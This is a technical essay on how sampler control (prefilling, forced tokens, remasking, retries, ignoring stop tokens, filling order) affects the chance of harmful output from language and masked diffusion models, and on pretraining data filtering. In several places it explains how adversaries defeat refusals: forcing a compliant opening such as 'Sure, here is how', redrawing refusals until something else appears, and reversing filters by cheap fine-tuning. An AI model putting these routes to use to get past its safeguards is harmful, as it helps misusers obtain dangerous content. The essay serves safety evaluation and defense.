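The table below compares four kinds of user. The API column describes Claude Fable 5.2. The other columns follow from who runs the sampler and what chat applications usually offer.

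| Power | Chat user | API user | Host of an open model | Owner of a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the text early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discard an answer and retry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose positions or remask, where the model allows it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set temperature and truncation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continue past the model's stop token | No | No | Yes | Yes |
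| Pick tokens | No | Only by prescribing a format | Yes | Yes |
| Supply the opening words | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry on formats refers to structured outputs, which let a developer require, for example, a response in a given data format. A format restricts which tokens can appear where, so it gives the developer narrow control over tokens even though prefilling is unavailable. How much harm this allows presumably depends on how detailed a format the API accepts.

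Hosts and owners have the same powers because both run the sampler. A host can pass some of these powers on to its customers and withhold others, so a customer of a strict host is in much the same position as the API user in the table. The guarantee then depends on the host's honesty, and checking which sampler a host really runs is a separate problem. The owner of a downloaded copy has no host that could withhold powers. As Struppek and colleagues note, somebody who runs a model locally can also disable any filters on its input and output.

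Owners can also change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Doing so doesn't count as scheduling, because a guarantee over schedules concerns one fixed set of probabilities and retraining replaces that set. The sampler that Jazbec and colleagues trained is a neural network, but it counts as a scheduler because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

Changing the prompt does not count as scheduling either. An API user can rewrite earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's own. With Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if the request also includes reasoning that the model produced after the altered passage, unless the developer has set the API to drop that reasoning. If the request is accepted, the rewritten turns become part of the prompt for the next response, so a guarantee that holds for every schedule but only one prompt does not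 cover this case.

The most powerful schedulers also make it hard to separate the model's behavior from the scheduler's. A scheduler that picks every token could consult another model or copy out a dangerous document. The harmful text would then come from the scheduler, and we would learn little about the model's safety from the failure of the guarantee.

### What it must do

So far, nothing prevents a scheduler from doing the same useless thing forever. People who verify concurrent programs rule this out with fairness assumptions. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives the example of two processes that share a number $x$, which starts at 0. One process keeps adding 1 to $x$ as long as $x$ is not negative, and the other sets $x$ to −1. The program ends only if the second process gets a turn, and a scheduler with no obligations might never give it one.

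Two common assumptions are weak fairness and strong fairness. Let $A$ be a set of actions, $s_j$ the state at step $j$, $\alpha_j$ the action taken there and $Act(s_j)$ the actions available there. An infinite run is

$$\text{weakly fair if}\quad \big(\forall^\infty j:\ Act(s_j)\cap A\neq\emptyset\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\exists^\infty j:\ \alpha_j\in A\big)$$

$$\text{strongly fair if}\quad \big(\exists^\infty j:\ Act(s_j)\cap A\neq\emptyset\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\exists^\infty j:\ \alpha_j\in A\big)$$

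where $\forall^\infty j$ means "for all but finitely many $j$" and $\exists^\infty j$ means "for infinitely many $j$". Under weak fairness, a scheduler cannot forever ignore an action that stays available without interruption. Under strong fairness, it cannot forever ignore an action that keeps becoming available, even with interruptions. Every strongly fair run is therefore weakly fair.

Plain unmasking needs neither assumption to finish as long as every pass fills at least one blank, because an answer with $L$ positions then takes at most $L$ passes under every schedule. A rule that fills only blanks where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold could stall if no blank qualifies, so it needs a fallback, such as filling the blank with the highest confidence.

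With remasking, the number of blanks can go up again, and the limit of $L$ passes no longer holds. In an answer with two positions, for example, the scheduler can fill or blank either position, and it can stop only when both are full. Suppose fairness applies separately to "fill 1", "fill 2" and "stop". None of the following schedules ever finishes.

| Schedule | Weakly fair? | Strongly fair? |
|---|---|---|
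| Fill 1, blank 1, and repeat | No, because "fill 2" is always available and never taken | No |
| Fill 1 and 2, then blank 1, fill 1, and repeat | Yes, because "stop" is unavailable whenever 1 is blank | No, because "stop" keeps becoming available |
| Fill 1, blank 1, fill 2, blank 2, and repeat | Yes | Yes, because "stop" never becomes available |

The schedule that alternates between the two positions satisfies even strong fairness, because it fills each position infinitely often and its moves never make stopping possible. A cap on remasking prevents this endless alternation. If the scheduler may blank at most $R$ positions in total, one at a time, it can make at most $L+R$ fills, so after at most $L+2R$ steps its only remaining move is to stop.

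A fair scheduler can also do damage by exploiting chance. In *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms*, Crouzen, Hahn and colleagues consider a network in which each computer repeatedly recalculates its distance to a central one, and any recalculation may go wrong with some probability. Whenever a computer has the right answer, the scheduler makes it recalculate until it gets a wrong one. An error eventually occurs with probability 1, so the other computers still get their turns and the scheduler is strongly fair. Yet the network never reaches a state in which every computer has the right answer. A sampler could follow the same pattern by remasking a refusal and redrawing it until something else appears. This application to decoding is an inference, but the definition of strong fairness does not rule out such a sampler.

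Crouzen and colleagues propose bounded fairness as a remedy. It sets a minimum and a maximum number of steps that each process must wait between its turns. They tested the idea by calculation on five computers that elect a leader while 10 percent of their steps go wrong. When the next computer to act is chosen at random, the network has a leader 76 percent of the time in the long run. The worst scheduler lowers this to 34 percent if each computer must act every 4 to 6 steps, and to 13 percent if each must act every 3 to 7 steps. A test with random turns would therefore give a figure about six times higher than the worst case, even for a fairly restricted scheduler. Evaluations that use a random filling order could mislead in the same way.

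Bounded fairness does not guarantee that remasking finishes either. The alternating schedule above never finishes, even though it fills each position exactly once every four steps and so meets any reasonable bound on waiting.

### Why fairness does not help safety

Fairness cannot always make a sampler finish, and it does not make the sampler safer either if the fairness assumption is realizable. A fairness assumption is realizable if every state the system can reach has at least one fair run starting from it, so that a scheduler can still behave fairly whatever it has done before. Baier and Katoen prove that, under such an assumption, a system satisfies a safety property on all its fair runs if and only if it satisfies the property on all its runs.

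If every run satisfies the safety property, then so does every fair run. For the converse, suppose that some run violates the property. That run has a bad beginning, which ends in a reachable state, so some fair run starts from that state. Appending this fair run to the bad beginning gives a run that also violates the property. The combined run is fair because weak and strong fairness depend only on what happens in the long run.

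A sampler's scheduler can therefore make whatever choices produce the harmful text and satisfy the fairness assumption afterward, because the assumption allows any finite delay and producing the text takes only finitely many steps. For a left-to-right model with a maximum length, the assumption excludes nothing, since every run is finite and Baier and Katoen count finite runs as fair.

The result extends from single runs to probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a tutorial by Baier, Katoen and Parker, calls a scheduler fair if its runs are fair with probability 1 from every state. If such a scheduler exists, an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state holds for all fair schedulers exactly when it holds for all schedulers. The proof resembles the one above. Given any scheduler, we can follow it long enough that nearly all the runs that will reach a bad state have done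 so, then switch to a fair one. The combined scheduler is fair, and its probability of harm can be made as close as we like to the original's. So assuming that schedulers are fair helps establish neither the "no harm" guarantee nor the "bounded harm" guarantee.

Fairness can, however, raise lower bounds. In Parker's example of the coin that a scheduler can toss or leave for later, the probability of tails ranged from 0 to 0.5. Fairness excludes the scheduler that delays the toss forever, which raises the lower bound to 0.5 and leaves the upper bound unchanged. All fair schedulers then give the same probability, so fairness can help establish equal distributions, at least for systems that can run forever.

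Randomness similarly affects only one kind of requirement. Aspnes explains that researchers used to require a consensus algorithm to always finish, and now require only that it finish with probability 1. Relaxing the requirement that the computers never decide on different values in the same way would make no difference, because any violation happens after finitely many coin flips and so has a probability above zero. Likewise, if a model produces only harmless texts with probability 1, its sampler cannot produce a harmful one.

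Fairness assumptions must be realizable. Baier and Katoen describe a two-state system that can stay in a good state or move to a bad one, from which it cannot return. If we assume that the system takes the action "stay in the good state" infinitely often, only the run that never leaves the good state meets the assumption, so the system looks safe even though it can move to the bad state. An assumption such as "the sampler keeps coming back to refusals" has the same defect if the sampler can reach a text from which no refusal is possible. It assumes the conclusion, and no scheduler can satisfy it after reaching that text.

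### Restrictions that do help

An assumption lowers the maximum probability of harm only if it excludes some finite beginnings or changes their probabilities. Honest sampling does this by removing the scheduler's control over temperature, truncation and tokens. In the toy model, it reduces the maximum to 0.0278, from 1 when the scheduler can choose tokens freely.

Obeying the stop token matters more than it may seem. Suppose the scheduler samples honestly but refuses to end the text when the toy model wants to stop after a refusal. The only option left is the harmful answer, so every refusal now leads to harm, and the total probability is

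$$0.98\times1+0.02\times0.90=0.998$$

The effect would be smaller in a real model, which has many other ways to continue, but the example shows that honest draws alone do not protect an answer whose safety depends on ending in time. A cap on retries helps because each new attempt is another chance for harmful text to appear.

These restrictions differ from fairness assumptions because a scheduler breaks them at a definite step, for example by ignoring the stop token or making one retry too many. A fairness assumption only requires the scheduler to do something eventually, so the scheduler can always delay a little longer without breaking it. Despite its name, bounded fairness belongs with these restrictions, because it is broken at the step where a process has waited too long. The theorem does not cover bounded fairness, and a deadline for filling certain positions could in principle make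 a sampler safer.

Someone must also enforce these restrictions. A company that serves a closed model can enforce honest sampling and the stop token in its own software. It can count retries within one account, but less easily across many. The owner of a downloaded copy can ignore all three restrictions, so a guarantee that assumes them protects against careless owners but not hostile ones.

When a restriction can be enforced, standard methods can take it into account. Crouzen and colleagues prove that if a rule lists the permitted actions after each history, one can build a new Markov decision process in which every scheduler satisfies the rule, and then calculate the worst case as usual. Each state must also store whatever information about the history the rule depends on, which may be a lot. For bounded fairness, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes, because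 each state has to include how long every process has waited. Honest sampling and the stop token need no extra memory, since they only remove actions. A cap of ten retries needs a counter from 0 to 10, which multiplies the number of states by at most 11.

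## Why no absolute guarantee survives free token choice

A scheduler that picks tokens freely can make the toy model give the harmful answer every time. The same is true of every real language model, however well its developer trained it. The argument for this is short, but some of its premises are open to doubt, and its conclusion is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

### The argument

1. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every step, whatever the text so far.
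2. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The model therefore gives every finite text a positive probability.
3. A scheduler with free token choice can pick any token that has a positive probability. It can therefore produce any text up to the length limit.
4. The judge classifies at least one of those texts as harmful.

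Some scheduler therefore produces a harmful text with probability 1. The "no harm" guarantee fails, and "bounded harm" holds only for the useless bound $p=1$. The only requirements that hold under every scheduler are those that every text meets, such as "the text has at most 4,000 tokens" when that is the length limit.

Wadhwa and colleagues define the responses a model can produce as all sequences of ordinary tokens followed by the end marker, so this set depends only on the vocabulary, not on the model's weights. A model trained to refuse can produce the same texts as a model trained to comply if they share a vocabulary. The same is true of masked diffusion models, because they also apply softmax at every blank, and a scheduler that picks the tokens can fill the blanks with any text in any order.

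Under honest sampling, the scheduler no longer chooses tokens, and premises 1, 2 and 4 imply only that the probability of harm is above zero. This is because any violation takes only finitely many draws, which is the same reason Aspnes gives for consensus algorithms. Aspnes also mentions researchers who gave up on certainty and tried to minimize the probability of disagreement, and "Bounded harm" takes the same approach to text.

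A positive probability can be extremely small. If a harmful text has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a thousand, the whole text has probability $10^{-300}$, and nobody will ever see it by sampling. The risk from sampling depends on the total probability of all harmful texts and how many attempts somebody can make.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt is independent and gives a harmful text with probability $p$. All $N$ attempts are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

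$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful text in } N \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^N$$

In the toy model, $p$ is 0.0278, so the probability of harm is slightly above 0.5 after 25 attempts and 0.94 after 100. If $p$ were one in a million, the probability after 100 attempts would be about one in ten thousand, and it would take roughly 693,000 attempts to reach 0.5.

The formula assumes that each sample is drawn without manipulation and with a fresh random seed. It also assumes that someone can identify the harmful text among the samples, which is easy for an insult but hard for a working chemical procedure that looks much like an incorrect one.

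### Weak points in the premises

Premise 1 is true of softmax but not of every sampler. If a sampler's truncation removes every path to a harmful text, a guarantee of "no harm" can hold, but only while somebody enforces the truncation.

Rounding can also make a token's probability exactly zero. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit number format is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score gets a probability of zero. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of about 17 is enough.

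These zeros offer little protection. They depend on the number format, and an owner can recompute the same scores in a more precise one. Nothing ensures that they fall on harmful texts. Most importantly, an owner who picks the tokens can append one with probability zero and run the model on the result, since the network accepts any sequence of tokens as input.

Premise 4 fails only if the judge accepts everything.

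### A scheduler that types

The more serious objection is that all four premises are true but don't matter. A scheduler that picks every token may supply all the harm itself, like a person typing. A text editor can also produce every text, and nobody calls text editors unsafe for that reason. So whether a harmful text is reachable doesn't measure harm at all.

This objection seems right, but it does not make every guarantee pointless. It shows that a guarantee should take into account how much the scheduler interferes. One way to do this is to charge for each forced token according to how unlikely the model found it. Forcing a token of probability $q$ costs $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so a token of probability one half costs 1 bit and a token of probability 1/1,024 costs 10. If $F$ is the set of positions at which the scheduler forces a token, the cost of producing the text $w$ is

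$$c(w)=\sum_{t\in F}\log_2\frac{1}{P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}$$

Tokens that the scheduler samples from the model's own distribution add no bits to the total. In the toy model, forcing compliance takes $\log_2(1/0.02)=5.64$ bits, and then forcing the harmful answer takes $\log_2(1/0.90)=0.15$ bits. The sum, rounded only after adding, is 5.80 bits, the fewest that can force a harmful text from start to finish. Forcing one that passes through a refusal takes 6.67 bits.

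| What the scheduler forces | Highest cost of any run, in bits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.0278 |
| The harmful answer, but only after compliance | 0.15 | 0.0298 |
| Compliance | 5.64 | 0.90 |
| Compliance, then the harmful answer | 5.80 | 1 |

The cost leads to a guarantee that holds for a whole class of schedulers. The derivation needs only the definitions above and does not come from published work on decoding. Take a scheduler that at each step either draws honestly or forces a token, and compare the probability of a text $w$ under it with the probability $P(w)$ under honest sampling. An honest draw contributes the same factor to both. A forced token contributes a factor of 1 instead of $q$, which multiplies the probability by $1/q$. A text that the scheduler can produce therefore has probability $2^{c(w)}P(w)$. If the scheduler never spends more than $B$ bits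 in a run, adding up the harmful texts gives

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{harmful text})\le 2^{B}\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm under honest sampling. If $p$ is one in a million, no scheduler with a budget of 10 bits can raise it above about one in a thousand. For the toy model the bound is loose. With 5 bits it allows a probability of 0.89, but the true maximum is 0.0298, because 5 bits cannot buy the compliant opening.

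The effects of repeated attempts and truncation can also be measured in bits. If one attempt produces a harmful text with probability $p$, the probability of at least one harmful text in $N$ attempts is at most $Np$, so repeated attempts add at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Truncation raises the probability of the tokens it keeps, and the logarithm of that increase can be counted in the same way. AWS's lowest top-p setting for Claude Fable 5 can multiply the probability of a 500-token text by up to 152, which adds at most 7.25 bits. With that setting and 1,000 attempts at a 500-token answer, a customer can multiply the probability of harm by at most about 152,000. To keep the resulting probability below one in a thousand, the probability under honest sampling would have to be below about seven in a billion.

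### What a bound in bits would show

Such a bound limits what can result from accidents and blind search, because an ordinary user who changes a setting, or someone attempting misuse who keeps pressing "retry", can apply only a limited number of bits of selection.

A low probability protects much less against somebody who knows which tokens to force than against somebody who keeps retrying. Suppose a model gives the opening "Sure, here is how" a probability of $2^{-40}$. Finding that opening by retrying would take about a trillion attempts, but typing it takes two seconds. Prefilling is so effective because the 40 bits measure how improbable the words are under the model, and a misuser can copy improbable words from a published attack.

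The bit count also doesn't measure how much help the misuser received. Two ways of getting a 500-token set of instructions could each take 40 bits. In one, the scheduler forces the opening and the model supplies every technical detail, so the misuser gains the procedure. In the other, the scheduler forces the three details that make the procedure work and the model writes the sentences around them, so the misuser gains only some help with prose. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator would have to check whether somebody without the dangerous knowledge could have chosen the forced tokens.

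The number of bits needed to force a single text word for word can also be misleading, because it is large for any long text, including a harmless recipe. Harmful instructions can be worded in many ways, and the probabilities of all these texts add up. In the toy model, the harmful text that is easiest to force takes 5.80 bits, but the two harmful texts together have probability 0.0278, which corresponds to 5.17 bits.

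A search can establish a partial guarantee. Wadhwa and colleagues let the user choose a tolerance $\epsilon$, and their program classifies every complete response whose probability exceeds it. If all of those are harmless and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, then forcing any harmful response in full takes at least 19.9 bits. This alone does not bound the total probability of harm, because very many rare harmful responses could remain.

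### Knowledge the model lacks

A scheduler can only bring out information that is in the weights or that it supplies itself. Suppose a dangerous procedure works with just one of 1,024 candidate ingredients, and nothing in the training data makes any candidate more likely than another. If the scheduler also has no information about which ingredient works, the output will name the right one with probability 1/1,024, at any temperature and in any filling order. Retrying does not help unless somebody can test the candidates, in which case the test supplies the missing information. This guarantee holds without enforcement for every schedule that adds no information of its own.

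Developers try to approximate an absolute guarantee by removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without such a filter. They used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker filter sent those documents to a small classifier and discarded only the ones it flagged. Even with the classifier used throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute needed for training.

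O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the stronger filter lowered accuracy from 42.97 to 35.37 percent. In a separate version, where the model never sees the options side by side, accuracy fell from 36.34 to 24.44 percent, about what guessing would give. Average scores on general knowledge fell only slightly, from 56.05 to 55.53 percent.

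In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which they call a 33 percent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model kept two-thirds of that margin, so it still had much of the relevant knowledge.

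Filtering single tokens from training data seems to work better than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model could match the filtered model's predictions of medical text with one seven-thousandth of the training computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models could still write medical words when a question contained them, but they almost always misused them, as in "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", so forcing the right vocabulary evidently does not bring the knowledge back.

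The effect of filtering has also grown with model size so far. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap on the removed subjects widened throughout. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

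The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. A model that can write fluent English can write a threat, so removing knowledge cannot guarantee that it won't.

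### Absent or only hidden

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but fails to show it. In the second case, some schedule might still bring the knowledge out. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts, helps distinguish the two cases. It changes the weights, so no guarantee over schedules covers it, but if a little fine-tuning restores a skill, the model probably had that skill all along.

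O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a much less reassuring result for medicine. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed 2.09 million. But 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, which could hardly contain the medical knowledge in all the removed documents, so the test probably partly measures how quickly a model picks up the style of medical articles.

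In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then restored the largest model's lost performance for under $80. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. Neither amount would stop a determined owner with the right data. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested that the data may be the main obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That argument is weak for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public.

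A model can also recover some filtered knowledge without the removed data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral measurements. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scraps of French in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

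A model can produce harmful output even if a safety classifier flagged nothing in its training data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained on 1.5 million web images that had all passed such a classifier still produced unsafe images 23.1 percent of the time. Unsafe images may be more like toxicity than like weapons knowledge, so the figure may not carry over to technical subjects.

### Supplying the text

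Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parameters and then delete those parameters, predicts the same weakness for its own method.

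The abstract would usually be in the prompt, which a guarantee over schedules holds fixed. But a scheduler that picks tokens can write the same abstract into the answer and let the model continue from there. So even perfect filtering cannot guarantee "no harm" under free token choice, though it does change how much forcing is needed. If the abstract has 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 4 bits each under the model, the scheduler needs 800 bits of forcing to write it, and in this case the misuser must already have the dangerous text to choose the tokens.

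It is harder to say how much the model then adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little when the text came from a search tool, because a person could have used the tool directly. That view fits their test questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. But a more capable model might combine a dozen papers that the same non-expert could not follow, and the test does not cover that case.

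O'Brien and colleagues were able to stop models from using supplied text with circuit breaking, a form of training after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. None of the defenses held when the attacker both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

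## When the order of filling changes the result

A scheduler that forces tokens can produce any text, so useful guarantees have to concern weaker schedulers. One weaker kind chooses only which blank of a masked diffusion model to fill next, and every token is sampled from the model's own distribution. If the order of filling never affected the distribution of finished texts, an evaluator could measure the probability of harm under one order and apply the result to every other. A short proof gives conditions under which the order has no effect. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, and fast samplers violate one of them by design.

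### One network, many distributions

DUEL, the framework of Turok and colleagues, describes a run by the positions it fills. Let $\sigma_t$ be the set of positions filled on pass $t$, and $\sigma_{<t}$ all the positions filled before that pass. An unmasking policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the possible choices of $\sigma_t$. These may depend on the tokens already in place, and therefore also on the network's current predictions. Writing $q$ for the network's probabilities, the probability of producing the text $x$ by the route $\sigma$ is

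$$P(x,\sigma)=\prod_{t}\;\pi(\sigma_t\mid x^{\sigma_{<t}})\prod_{\ell\in\sigma_t}q(x^\ell\mid x^{\sigma_{<t}})$$

The total probability of $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all routes to $x$. Each policy weights the routes differently, so one network defines a family of distributions.

For a text of $L$ tokens the sum has more than $L!$ terms, but under a deterministic rule only one of them is above zero, because every other route departs from the rule at some pass. To find the route that follows the rule, we start from blanks, see which positions the rule would fill, put the tokens of $x$ there, and repeat. The probability of $x$ is the product of the network's probabilities along this route, and computing it takes as many runs of the network as generating the text would. An evaluator can therefore compute exactly how likely a rule is to produce a particular harmful answer, even one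 too rare to turn up in samples.

Turok and colleagues apply this to five common rules:

| Rule | Blanks it fills next |
|---|---|
| Left to right | The $k$ leftmost |
| Greedy confidence | The $k$ whose top token has the highest probability |
| Probability margin | The $k$ whose top token leads the runner-up by the most |
| Confidence threshold | All whose top token reaches a set probability |
| KLASS | All that reach the threshold and whose predictions have changed little since the last pass |

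The last two fill the single most confident blank when no blank qualifies. Rules that pick positions at random still fit the formula, but many routes then contribute to the sum. Remasking does not fit the formula, because a run may fill the same position several times.

### When the order makes no difference

The result needs three conditions.

1. The network's predictions are consistent. That is, some single distribution $p$ over finished texts satisfies $q(x^\ell\mid x^S)=p(x^\ell\mid x^S)$ for every partial text $x^S$ and every blank $\ell$.
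2. The sampler fills one blank per pass, draws the token honestly and never changes it afterward.
3. The choice of the next position depends only on the tokens already in place, and perhaps on coin flips unrelated to the token draws.

Under these conditions, every unmasking policy produces each text $x$ with probability $p(x)$.

For the proof, start with a deterministic rule. The probability of $x$ is the product of the network's probabilities along the replayed route. By consistency, each factor is a ratio of two probabilities under $p$:

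$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}q(x^{\sigma_t}\mid x^{\sigma_{<t}})=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{p(x^{\sigma_{\le t}})}{p(x^{\sigma_{<t}})}=p(x)$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which is the chain rule of probability. The decoding rule may take different routes for different texts, but the product is $p(x)$ on every route. If $p(x)=0$, one of the factors is zero, so the product is still $p(x)$. For a randomized policy, the token factors also multiply to $p(x)$ on every route, and the policy's probabilities for the routes to $x$ add up to 1, so the total probability of generating $x$ is again $p(x)$.

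This result is known for orders chosen in advance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, derive it from the chain rule, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) also states it. The extension to orders that depend on the text is an inference from Turok and colleagues' formula.

The extension matters for safety because it covers the strong adversary. A scheduler that reads every token and picks positions to cause harm still produces exactly the same distribution as one that fills from left to right. The "equal distributions" guarantee therefore holds for the whole class of schedulers. It applies only to finished texts, so a scheduler that is allowed to stop early can still gain by choosing what to fill first.

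### Breaking the conditions

Texts with two positions are enough to show that the conditions matter. The first token is $a$ or $b$, the second is $c$ or $d$, and the forbidden text is $ad$.

Suppose the texts $ac$ and $bd$ have probability 0.5 each. If the sampler fills one blank at a time, the first token it picks determines the other, so $ad$ never appears. If it fills both blanks in one pass, it draws $a$ and $d$ independently, each with probability 0.5, so $ad$ appears with probability 0.25. Similarly, if a model is equally likely to answer a question about bleach and ammonia with "never mix" or "always separate", filling both words at once would produce "always mix" a quarter of the time, although the model gives that answer probability zero.

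If a network's predictions are inconsistent, the order of filling can change the probability of an output even when each pass samples only one token from the predicted distribution. Suppose that when both positions are blank, the network gives $a$ probability 0.5 in the first position and $d$ probability 0.5 in the second. Once $a$ is in place, it gives $d$ probability 0.02, so filling left to right produces $ad$ with probability $0.5\times0.02=0.01$. Once $d$ is in place, it gives $a$ probability 0.2, so filling right to left produces $ad$ with probability $0.5\times0.2=0.10$, ten times as much. No single distribution could produce all four numbers, because the two products would have to be equal.

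Greedy choice can make the output depend on the order of filling even when the network is perfectly consistent. Suppose $ad$ is the forbidden text, and the network gives $ac$ probability 0.25, $ad$ 0.35 and $bc$ 0.40. In the first position, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.60 to 0.40, and after $a$ the more likely token is $d$, so filling the first position first always produces $ad$. In the second position, $c$ leads $d$ by 0.65 to 0.35, and with $c$ in place the more likely token is $b$, so filling the second position first always produces $bc$ and never the forbidden text. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. At temperature 0.5, $ad$ has probability 0.46 if the first position is filled first and 0.22 if the second is, while sampling at temperature 1 gives 0.35 in either order.

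Remasking lets a scheduler throw away draws it does not want. If unwanted results have total probability $u$ and the scheduler redraws until it gets something else, a wanted result $x$ ends up with probability

$$p(x)\,(1+u+u^2+\dots)=\frac{p(x)}{1-u}$$

This is the original distribution conditioned on avoiding the unwanted results. With the same three texts, a scheduler that discards every text ending in $c$ always gets $ad$, after about three attempts on average. But if the sampler blanks and redraws positions on a timetable set in advance, and the network is consistent, each redraw comes from the correct conditional distribution and $p$ does not change.

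The third condition fails when the scheduler has access to the random numbers in advance. Suppose each of the four texts has probability 0.25. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 for each token. A number below 0.5 gives $a$ in the first position or $c$ in the second, and a higher number gives $b$ or $d$. Producing $ad$ therefore takes a low number in the first position and a high one in the second. A scheduler with access to the next two numbers can choose the order that puts the low number in the first position, so it gets $ad$ whenever one number is low and the other is high. That happens half the time, which is twice the original probability of $ad$.

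### How consistent real networks are

In *Path-Dependent Denoising*, Kim (2026) proves that a network which has learned the exact conditional probabilities of its training data is consistent, meaning it gives the same distribution in every filling order, because those probabilities all come from one joint distribution. Kim also points out that the usual architecture doesn't force an imperfect network to be consistent, and treats exact consistency as a special case.

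The order of filling can plausibly change the result because one network of limited size has to make so many kinds of prediction. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022), in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, count $N2^{N-1}$ kinds for $N$ positions, one for each blank and each set of filled positions. Two positions give four kinds, although two are enough to determine the distribution, and 100 positions give about $6\times10^{31}$. Shih and colleagues got a better fit by training on fewer of them, so that each set of filled positions could be reached in only one order. Ordinary masked diffusion training instead weighs all orders equally, as Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025) note in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, even though samplers in practice favor some orders.

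Kim reduces consistency to a test on pairs of blanks. Given a candidate token for each of two blanks, Kim compares the probability of the pair when the sampler fills one blank first with its probability when the sampler fills the other first. The logarithm of the ratio is zero if the two probabilities are equal. In the inconsistent example above, it is $\log_2(0.01/0.10)$, or −3.3 bits. Repeatedly swapping neighbors turns any order into any other, so all orders give the same probabilities for a block of blanks exactly when no such swap changes them. The log ratio between two orders is the sum of the log ratios for the swaps that turn one into the other. Kim's paper is purely theoretical, but anyone who can read a network's probabilities could run the test.

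Because the gaps add up, a network that is nearly consistent may still give a weak guarantee. Suppose that no prediction exceeds the matching probability under some distribution $p$ by more than $\delta$ bits. Multiplying along the replayed route, as in the proof, gives for every rule that fills one blank per pass

$$\Pr(\text{harmful text})\le 2^{\delta L}\,p(\text{harmful text})$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, each prediction is at most 7 percent too high, but over 100 tokens the bound still allows the probability of harm to grow by a factor of 1,024. The errors presumably cancel in part, but a scheduler that picks the filling order will search for one in which they don't.

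The best evidence about actual networks comes from Turok and colleagues' measurements of perplexity, which is low when a model gives real text a high probability. They scored 1,000 held-out web texts with a 110-million-parameter model that writes 16-token blocks in left-to-right order, so the rules below could change the filling order only within a block.

| Rule | 8 tokens per pass | 4 per pass | 2 per pass | 1 per pass |
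|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 240.27 | 109.00 | 44.51 | 21.46 |
| Greedy confidence | 165.48 | 67.15 | 34.74 | 22.04 |
| Probability margin | 141.31 | 57.66 | 32.33 | 22.35 |

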